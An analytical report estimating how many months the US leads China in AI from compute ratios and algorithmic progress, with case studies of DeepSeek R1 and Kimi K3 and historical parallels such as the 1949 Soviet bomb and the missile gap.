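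Current estimates suggest that a g of 10, though convenient for arithmetic, may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Anson Ho's best guess is that methods improve by a factor of 10 a year, which would make g about 50. *The Price of Progress* gives a lower estimate for methods, a factor of 3 a year, which would make g 15, although its estimate describes savings in running models.

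Training compute may not keep growing so fast. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Training compute has grown faster partly because developers put more chips into each run and train for longer, and they can't do either indefinitely. If training compute slowed to the pace of chip sales and methods still improved tenfold a year, g would be 25.

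One can also estimate g without knowing how fast methods improve. If ECI scores rise by 14 points a year, and each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 points, a year's progress is equivalent to an 8.5-fold increase in compute.

| g | Basis | Central lead if R is 5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | ECI scores | 9 months | 0–18 months |
| 10 | Illustration | 8 months | 0–17 months |
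| 15 | Training compute 5×, methods 3× | 7 months | 0–14 months |
| 25 | Chip sales 2.5×, methods 10× | 6 months | 0–12 months |
| 50 | Training compute 5×, methods 10× | 5 months | 0–10 months |

The bottom of the interval stays at about zero because g changes only how many months a given ratio corresponds to, not who is ahead.

It is hard to choose between the rows. Ho himself finds a tenfold yearly gain in methods puzzling, because it would imply that DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two don't look that different as algorithms, though better data could explain much of the gain. But the figure of 8.5 could easily be too low. *Secret Sauce* found that major developers get more performance per unit of compute than small ones. If the developers with the largest runs also had the best methods, those methods account for part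 of the 6.5 points, and the true effect of compute is smaller. Each point of progress would then be equivalent to more compute, and g would be higher.

These intervals also assume that g is known. Epoch AI published Ho's 80% interval for progress in methods, which is a factor of 2 to 50 a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies a g between 10 and 250. The central lead is then 8.4 months at the lowest g and 3.5 months at the highest.

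For the forward-looking lead, g should reflect how fast a follower can reduce the compute it needs to match an existing model. MIRI expected that compute to fall about 20-fold over the coming year. One reader who thought MIRI's highest figure was too high still agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. If the compute needed fell 20-fold in a year and the follower's own training compute grew fivefold, a follower with a fifth of the leader's effective compute would reach the leader's present level in about four months.

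### Why a lead in months shrinks when progress speeds up

If R stays at 5 while g rises from 10 to 100, the lead falls from 8.4 months to 4.2, although the follower still has a fifth of the leader's effective compute. The leader now moves through each level of capability twice as fast, so it passed the follower's present level more recently.

Something like this may have happened in 2024. At the same slope, a fivefold advantage in effective compute is worth about 10.5 ECI points. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, and at that pace the advantage would have been a lead of 21 months. At the present pace of 14 points a year, it is a lead of 9 months. An official who saw only the lead in months might conclude that the rival had more than halved the gap, even though the ratio of effective compute between the two countries hadn't changed.

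The effect may also differ by subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The same R could then mean a shorter lead in mathematics and programming than in other subjects.

Whether both countries accelerate makes a large difference. Suppose R starts at 5, and over the next year the leader's effective compute grows 100-fold while the follower's grows tenfold. R rises to 50. The backward-looking lead is then 10 months, only slightly longer than before, but the follower would need more than 20 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. Published leads are mostly backward-looking, so they would show little of this increase in catch-up time.

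A shorter lead does matter in itself if a government's response takes a fixed amount of time. If negotiating an agreement or replacing vulnerable software takes six months, a lead of 8.4 months leaves enough time but a lead of 4.2 months doesn't, regardless of how R has changed.

### Errors that move together

The square-root calculation works only if the errors are independent, and for several reasons they probably aren't. A government running a secret national project would try to hide how many chips it has, how concentrated they are, and its best methods. Outsiders would then underestimate all three together.

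Methods that depend on scale have a similar effect. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the benefit from newer methods grew by a factor of about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a project with three times the compute that outsiders assumed would also get about 1.5 times as much benefit from its methods. Outsiders would then underestimate its effective compute by a factor of 4.5, which is worth almost 8 months at a g of 10, compared with 5.7 months for the error in compute alone.

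Other errors partly cancel. If analysts know how good a released model is and then learn that its developer used fewer chips than they thought, they should conclude that its methods were better than they thought, and their estimate of its effective compute should stay the same. *Secret Sauce* also reports weak evidence that developers who concentrate on smaller models use compute more efficiently, so a country that devotes less compute to the frontier might make up some of the difference.

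| Relation between the errors | Lead at g = 10 | Lead at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 to 17 months | 0 to 10 months |
| Share and efficiency partly cancel (correlation −0.5) | 2 to 15 months | 1 to 9 months |
| All partly move together (correlation 0.5) | −3 to 20 months | −2 to 12 months |
| All move together completely (correlation 1) | −6 to 22 months | −3 to 13 months |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a country that publishes many models, because tests of those models limit the errors. Tests don't limit the errors for a hidden project, the case that worries governments most, so the third row is more realistic there. It gives a chance of about 12% that the rival is ahead, compared with 5% if the errors are independent.

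Some errors also go mainly in one direction, which shifts the whole interval. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in its chart of AI computing clusters include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. If China's true stock were 1.5 times the verified one, a lead of 0 to 17 months would become minus 2 to 15 months.

### Which inputs matter most

Smuggling is one of the smaller sources of error, though it gets a lot of attention. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Using the upper bound of 1.6 million instead raises the total to about 2.9 million, or 1.5 times as much. The table compares this with other changes that would shorten the American lead.

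| Change on the Chinese side | Effective compute rises by | Months at g = 10 | Months at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei turns its remaining parts into chips (330,000 H100e) | 1.2× | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Beijing admits the H200s reported in Hong Kong (600,000 H100e) | 1.3× | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Smuggling is at Epoch AI's upper bound | 1.5× | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Methods are 3 times as efficient as assumed | 3× | 5.7 | 3.4 |
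| Frontier work gets 3 times the assumed share | 3× | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| The largest project's share rises from 10% to 50% | 5× | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| A discovery has as large an effect as reasoning | 10× | 12.0 | 7.1 |

New evidence of smuggling would usually have to involve a very large number of chips to change the estimated lead by even a month. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The discrepancy is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, or about 170,000 H100e at the price in the Supermicro case. Adding all of these to the median estimate would reduce the lead by less than half a month.

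Errors in the American total matter even less, because that total is so large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping mistake about Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, more than its median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China. If g is 10, removing a million H100e from the American total would shorten the lead by about a third of a month, compared with two months for adding a million to China's.

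In the illustrative calculation, most of the uncertainty comes from how the countries use their chips. The number of chips accounts for only about 9% of the variance. Knowing both countries' chip counts exactly would narrow the margin from 8.5 months either way to 8.1. Knowing the relative efficiency exactly instead would narrow it to 6.3, and knowing the shares as well would narrow it to 2.6.

An exact count would also go out of date quickly. If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, each year's sales are 1.5 times all previous sales combined. The Institute for Progress estimated that the US would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips reached China through exports or smuggling. If the US took three quarters of a year's new chips and China got 1/31 as much, the ratio of US to Chinese stocks would rise from 5.4 to almost 11. That would add about three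 and a half months to the lead at a g of 10. Some chips did reach China in 2026, so the actual change should be smaller.

National totals may be the wrong comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. For a training run confined to one site, that ratio would amount to a lead of about 14 months at a g of 10, or 8 months at a g of 50.

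### Published estimates

Few publications estimate how much of a lead in time a country's compute advantage gives it, and those that do give ranges without the probability that the true value falls inside them.

The clearest attempt at a combined estimate is AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that the US had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5. It then assumes that China pools most of its chips in a national project with 10% of the world's compute, while American chips remain scattered and the leading American project has 15 to 20%. This makes the ratio between the two projects only 1.5 to 2.

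At a g of 10, that ratio gives a lead of 2 to 3.6 months. For a six-month lead, the American project would also need methods about 1.6 times as efficient as China's, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US is probably ahead in methods. The estimate depends heavily on how many of its chips China pools. If it pooled only half as many, the lead would be 3.6 months longer.

The AI Futures Project argues that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would do little to help China make up the difference, because in its model of automated research, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because if the effect of extra researchers followed the same power law at every size, two to four times as many would speed up research by 1.4 to 1.9 times. If efficiency normally grows tenfold a year, even the lower figure would make China's methods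 about 2.4 times as efficient after one year as they would otherwise have been. But a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce this gain, and rivals would copy some of the results.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a longer lag. It describes a Chinese strategy of accepting less compute, and therefore weaker models, for about ten years while Chinese chipmakers catch up. Smuggling and stolen advances would keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five. If the US has ten times China's compute, a lag of one to two years implies a g of 3 to 10, which is at or below the low end of current estimates.

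Epoch AI doesn't convert its comparison into months, but its figures make the conversion possible. If distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap three- to fivefold, in line with Epoch's guess of "several times", R falls to between 2 and 3.3. That is a lead of 4 to 6 months if g is 10 and 2 to 4 months if g is 50.

*AI Sovereignty* is closer to a full national model but calls its findings "extremely preliminary" and notional, so it isn't evidence for any particular lead.

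### Do capability tests make all this unnecessary?

Tests measure the combined result of chips, shares and methods, so an analyst who has them might not need to estimate each input. They also show where released models stand far more precisely than the input estimates do. Kimi K3 was about five months behind, with a plausible range of three to seven, and the later score of 157.3 from Epoch AI leaves that range about the same. If an analyst combines this with the input estimate of 8.4 months, give or take 8.5, and weights each by the inverse square of its margin, the tests get 18 times the weight. The combined estimate is 5.2 months, give or take 1.9, which is almost the same as the estimate from tests alone.

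*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and questions whether compute predicts national leads at all. It notes that the US has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. It argues that these advantages haven't produced durable gaps in capability, because more efficient methods let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

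But even a tenfold advantage doesn't imply a long lead when progress is fast. If g is 50, it amounts to a lead of seven months, which is also the average lag Epoch AI measured for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025. The match is partly luck, since g could easily be 15 or 100. Still, one would expect a short lag to persist for years if the US kept a large advantage in compute while both countries improved quickly.

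Tests also show only what a rival did with the compute it chose to use, while an official worried about an overhang wants to know what the rival could do with the rest. Suppose tests put the rival five months behind, and g is 10. If the rival used 10% of its chips for its best model, raising that share to 50% would put it about three months ahead of the leader's present position once it had trained a new model. If it was already using 50%, even putting every chip into one project would leave it more than a month behind. The official would need an estimate of the rival's inputs to know which case is real.

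RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. A Chinese model that matches an American one is therefore weak evidence that China could run as many copies or experiments as the United States.

The interval around scaling01's 11-month projection for Mythos Preview is much narrower than any based on inputs, because the projection extends a trend in test scores and so assumes that Chinese developers' compute and methods will keep improving as they have before. Someone who suspects that China is about to draw on a reserve has reason to doubt that assumption, and should use an interval closer to the wider ones based on inputs.

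## Case reports: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Twice since the start of 2025, a Chinese company has released a model that convinced many Americans within days that the US lead in AI was much smaller than they had thought. Both times the first reports exaggerated the change, and investors and politicians reacted before better evidence was available.

### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024, and few people outside the industry took much notice. In January 2025 it released R1, which added reasoning training to V3. R1 mainly upset the common belief that a company had to spend billions of dollars to come near the best American models, because DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's progress caught many national security officials and researchers off guard.

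On Monday 27 January, investors sold Nvidia shares because they feared that cheap models would reduce demand for its chips. The company lost $589 billion in market value, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. That was the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, more than twice the previous record of $279 billion. California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* puts the loss at $593.7 billion.

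Closing prices support both figures. Nvidia's shares fell 16.9%, from $142.62 on the Friday to $118.51 on the Monday. Dividing each figure by that $24.11 drop gives 24.4 and 24.6 billion shares, so the figures probably differ only in the share count used. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

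### One training run or a whole programme

DeepSeek's $6 million was the cost of training one model. Commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, which also paid for chips, experiments and models that were never released.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips (a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s), which would have cost about $1 billion. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, $6 million buys three million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips could provide in two and a half days. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories.

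He also argued that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. DeepSeek trained V3 up to a year after American developers had trained the models it came close to, so a model of equal quality should have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in training cost, which halves the expected cost again:

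expected saving = 4 × 2 = 8 times

V3 was on trend if the American model cost $48 million (8 times $6 million), and behind the trend if it cost less. Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and he thought V3 was on trend at best.

The factor of two is the least certain step, because it is Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's model. If V3 had been just as good as a $48 million American model, it would have cost half of what the trend predicted, a lead of about six months at his rate of progress. The result also depends on the yearly rate. At 2.7-fold, the usual historical baseline, V3 would have been slightly ahead of the trend, and at tenfold it would have been well behind.

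Amodei considers R1 less of an engineering achievement than V3. Reasoning training was still so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model cheaply. Interconnects, researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, credits DeepSeek with switching to reasoning training faster than many American companies.

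Amodei wrote the essay to defend export controls, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but later events supported him on the main point. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that demand for computing power rose as reasoning models spread. Investors had therefore been wrong to expect a surplus of chips. Months after the crash, US government tests found American models ahead of DeepSeek's on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek "lags far behind", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The tests came too late to show how large the gap had been in January.

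Amodei had urged the US government to ban sales of the H20 to China. The government imposed a licence requirement soon afterwards, in April 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that R1 was the reason.

### Kimi K3: the first week

By mid-2026, the usual belief was that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. A week before K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

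Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was competitive with Fable 5. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early tests might overstate its performance in real work. Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until 27 July, so outsiders could not yet run the model themselves.

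Axios' next article was headlined "China just erased America's AI lead", but its text said only that the lead "may have collapsed", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were building newer systems that could restore some distance. Fedasiuk, the American Enterprise Institute fellow quoted earlier, went further in his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", which put the gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) opened with the same estimate.

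Some early reactions were closer to what later tests found, but they didn't get headlines like Axios'. Dean Ball, a former government adviser who works at OpenAI, thought K3 matched the best public models of early 2026 at programming, and Lambert guessed that the gap was now three to five months.

On 17 July David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called K3's results "concerning". He blamed bans on new data centres and a proposal for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* points out that he had argued against such rules for years. Sacks told Axios that he believed the US would win if it kept to Trump's policies.

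Chip shares fell on 17 July, but K3 was only part of the reason. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was down 3.9% at 9.55 a.m., which put it in a bear market, according to Leon and Stamm's *US stocks plunge as concerns of 'DeepSeek 2.0' hit chipmakers*. A bear market usually means a fall of at least 20% from a recent high, so most of the decline must have come before K3. By the close the index was down only 1.6% on the day and the Nasdaq 100 was down 1.5%, according to AskFuzz, which also mentions tension in the Persian Gulf and rising oil prices. These falls were far smaller than Nvidia's 17% fall. Ten days earlier, before K3's release, the chip index had lost 4.65% in a day after Samsung's results disappointed investors, as Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reported.

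On 22 July the White House's Michael Kratsios made the distillation accusation described earlier and also alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia Blackwell servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). The next day, UK AISI and CAISI published the cyber tests in which K3 did much worse than the best American models. Lutnick responded that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", according to a post on Damus (2026). Other tests support this claim, but the ones he cited were preliminary and covered only cyber capability.

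An official who had to make a decision between 16 and 23 July would have had Moonshot's claims, some public rankings and a lot of alarmed commentary, but no government test. The test didn't end the alarm when it came. Four days later, *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, kept that headline even though it acknowledged the Commerce Department's view that the US still led.

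### From September to November

Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI overtook it, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The fall in rank doesn't show how many months K3 was behind the leaders. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, still called the gap between the United States and China "narrow and fragile".

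In November the US adopted the licence rule on rented chips described earlier. It applies to foreign data centres that provide Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). This threshold is about 0.1% of King's lower estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rent, so the rule should affect every large cluster they use.

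Z.ai missed its planned release that month of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that the chip rule could delay the model into early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

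A day after these reports, Ahmed forecast a lag of up to nine months, which is plausible. K3 was about five months behind in July, so the lag would have reached nine months by late November if no Chinese developer had improved on it. Several Chinese developers released new models in that time, which may have kept the lag shorter.

### What caused the surprises

Hidden chips explain little of the reaction to R1. DeepSeek had far more chips than its $6 million figure suggested, but Amodei thought it had probably bought most of them legally. He wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the export controls.

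Chips probably mattered more for K3. KIberblick reports that The Information found Nvidia chips rented abroad to be decisive in its development. Analysts knew about such rentals in principle, since ChinaTalk had counted about a million H100e of them that spring, but they were less able to tell how many a single company could use for training. Lambert points out that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve and can put a larger share of their compute into training. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch, which is consistent with it having set aside few chips for customers.

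Better methods helped in both cases, but they improved at a normal pace. Moonshot says changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, which it had released a year earlier. That gain is within the normal range for a year of progress and is worth about 6 ECI points at the slope used earlier. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said after K3's release that a talented small team had made up for much of its shortage of compute.

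Researchers disagree about how much distillation explains K3's results. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought distillation alone could not explain them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considered it an important part of the explanation and noted that K3 often identifies itself as Claude (interviewed in Froman, 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). Blocking distillation seems to have delayed Z.ai, which is some evidence that the technique helps Chinese developers. But that account comes from a single anonymous source and concerns Z.ai, not Moonshot.

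Poor prior estimates best explain why both shocks were so sudden. Anyone who had followed V3 could have expected something like R1. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the panic came from people who had missed the earlier steps. K3 was close to the existing trend for Chinese models, and its lag of about five months was just below the range that policymakers believed. Many of them had apparently taken an estimate of China's past lag as a guarantee that its next release would be as far behind.

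Both companies wanted publicity, however, so outsiders could test their models within days and correct the first impression. A secret government project wouldn't allow outside testing.

### Policy responses and the use of force

The documented American responses to K3 were legal and commercial. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed a formal investigation into whether firms like Moonshot were using advanced American chips, according to Schwartz. Officials also considered banning Chinese models in the US, an idea that predates K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of theft while defending open-weight models in general. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce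 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

The November rule on rented chips was the strongest measure. It affects the kind of access that Moonshot reportedly relied on, so K3 may well have contributed to the rule, but American concern about overseas rentals predated K3.

Much of the alarm was about money and market share. Before K3 came out, Chinese models already held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In a Washington Post article republished by The Nightly, Fedasiuk said the contest was over who would provide "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". Senator Tom Cotton raised concerns about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models in a letter to Lutnick, which Cotton's office published as *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026).

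Some officials spoke of AI as a security threat. In June, before K3, CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared it to "digital nuclear weapons". In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against the country and named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make hacking easier. McGuire wanted to ban Chinese models partly because they might insert flaws into American software. But he proposed extending the American lead by cutting off China's access to American computing power. Neither he nor Sacks, Lutnick or Cotton called for sabotage or attack.

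Most of them used K3 to support policies they already favoured, as Amodei had used R1 to argue for tighter export controls. Sacks wanted less regulation at home, and McGuire wanted more restrictions on China. Their statements are good evidence that a shrinking lead creates political pressure, but poor evidence that it makes a government more willing to use force. Secret military planning wouldn't appear in press reports, and the strongest public measure four months after K3's release was still a licence requirement.

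## Historical cases: earlier technologies and misjudged weapons programmes

The reactions to R1 and K3 cover less than two years. The history of older technologies gives a longer record of how often progress jumps. Declassified files show what governments believed about a rival's weapons and how they acted when those beliefs were wrong.

### The search for other overhangs

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, is the most direct search for precedents. It covers several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and identifies no good example of an overhang. An overhang would appear as a steady trend, an externally imposed pause, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend, driven by parts that had kept improving during the pause.

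The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped record attempts in 1939, and drivers made little progress until 1963. Engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. Around the time a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The rapid improvement lasted two years, and the record didn't quite reach its pre-war trend. Few people spend much on record-breaking cars, which may be why nobody used a jet engine sooner. A government would probably not leave a strategic technology unused for so long.

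Optical cables look even more like an overhang. Progress stalled, then caught up with the old trend once engineers had three improvements that worked only in combination. AI Impacts doesn't count this case because it was looking for precedents for a ban on AI development, and this pause had technical causes. The case is still relevant to rivalry between states, since an algorithmic overhang also consists of capability that can't be used until someone finds a missing idea.

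AI Impacts suggests several reasons why bans rarely create overhangs. Governments seldom lift them completely. In 1975, for example, biologists replaced a moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA with strict guidelines. Investors and researchers also leave a banned field, and suppliers lose a customer. These reasons apply to a long, general pause, but much less to a state that moves working chips from one job to another.

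A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that many technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The post already contains a partial answer, which is that AI developers buy so many advanced chips that a pause would slow chip improvement too, whereas racing drivers have no effect on the market for jet engines. That answer works for a worldwide pause, but if only one country paused, demand from the others would keep chips improving.

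Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted battleship building between the wars. The United States entered the Second World War with seven fleet carriers and one smaller escort carrier. Counting an escort carrier as 30% of a fleet carrier, the American total grew from 7.3 to 61.2 by 1945, and aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years. Another commenter replied that the US would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The original author then found tonnage figures that seemed to show catch-up growth in the American navy but not in most others, and later learned that the figures were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The example is weak evidence about the effect of treaties, but it shows that a country can use its industrial capacity to increase its stock of a key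 weapon eightfold within about four years.

### How often progress jumps

Jumps are easier to count than overhangs, though they can have other causes. AI Impacts measures them in years:

size of jump = (progress made ÷ past progress per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

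AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, many of them in trends too irregular for the jump to mean much. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged that only ten events had clearly produced a jump of more than a century, among them the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The researchers had picked trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump.

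Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. But that threshold is far too high for judging rivalry in AI, where much smaller jumps matter. In the earlier example, a rival that concentrates its chips and finds a better method gains about 17 ECI points, or about 15 months of progress at 14 points a year. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted a jump of that size, but it is three times the lag of about five months measured for Kimi K3.

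Smaller jumps seem to be common, at least in electronics. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million components from distributors' catalogues. They counted a substantial advance whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% from one observed year to the next. Across 29 capabilities, 78% of these bursts lasted a single year. On average, the first year accounted for 79% of the improvement over three years, although that figure is high partly because each three-year window starts with a substantial advance. When they tried to forecast advances in 204 capabilities, adding data on the products for sale and the competition between manufacturers didn't improve the forecasts. Components are very different from AI models, but this result is a reason to be cautious about using market data to predict the next jump.

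Some jumps were predictable from other data. Grace describes how aeroplanes became faster every year but couldn't cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have expected this, but they could not have predicted it from the record of Atlantic crossings alone. Similarly, a country's chips and methods could improve for some time without affecting its best released model, until engineers solved a last problem such as linking the chips.

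*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on improvements, because when researchers solve one part of a problem, the other parts still limit overall progress. It makes an exception for large paradigm changes. Grace's data suggest that such a change may also affect the rate of progress after the jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a government surprised by a rival's model should also expect the rival's next model sooner.

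### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In October 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further analysis made the estimate less accurate. By July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one.

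The analysts' biggest error was to believe that a uranium shortage was holding the Soviet programme back. They thought so because the United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore and Western export controls covered equipment for processing it. They relied on pre-war geological surveys and had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were mining in the Urals.

The analysts had indirect evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts reasoned that known Soviet uranium reserves couldn't support such a large programme, so they discounted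 the calcium report when they should have doubted their estimate of the reserves.

They also based their estimate of the Soviet timetable on the American project. But the Soviets had help that the Americans hadn't had, including German scientists, published American reports and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test, says that spies in the American project also saved the Soviets a year or two. An analyst who estimates China's progress from its known chips, and assumes that export controls work, risks a similar mistake. Like the Bitterfeld calcium, a Chinese model that seems too good for those chips is a reason to doubt the count.

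An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test on 3 September 1949. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientific intelligence work still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. Burr notes that Moscow had wanted to keep the test secret so that Washington would have no reason to speed up its own programme.

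The next error was an overestimate. In October the US Air Force reported that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Even at the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons. The Soviet Union surprised American analysts again in August 1953 by testing a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

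In 1949 the United States still had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, which gave it a temporary strategic advantage. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war had become widespread since 1945, although leaders were often cryptic about it. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68* considered the option openly and rejected it. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender, that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The document concluded that the threat was "more immediate than had previously been estimated" and recommended a rapid military build-up. Burr writes that having the bomb encouraged Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

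### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, many Americans came to believe it was building ICBMs earlier and in greater numbers than the United States. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the tests.

The figures for 1960 in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last two rows come from an interagency estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

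| When | Who | Soviet ICBM launchers ready in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
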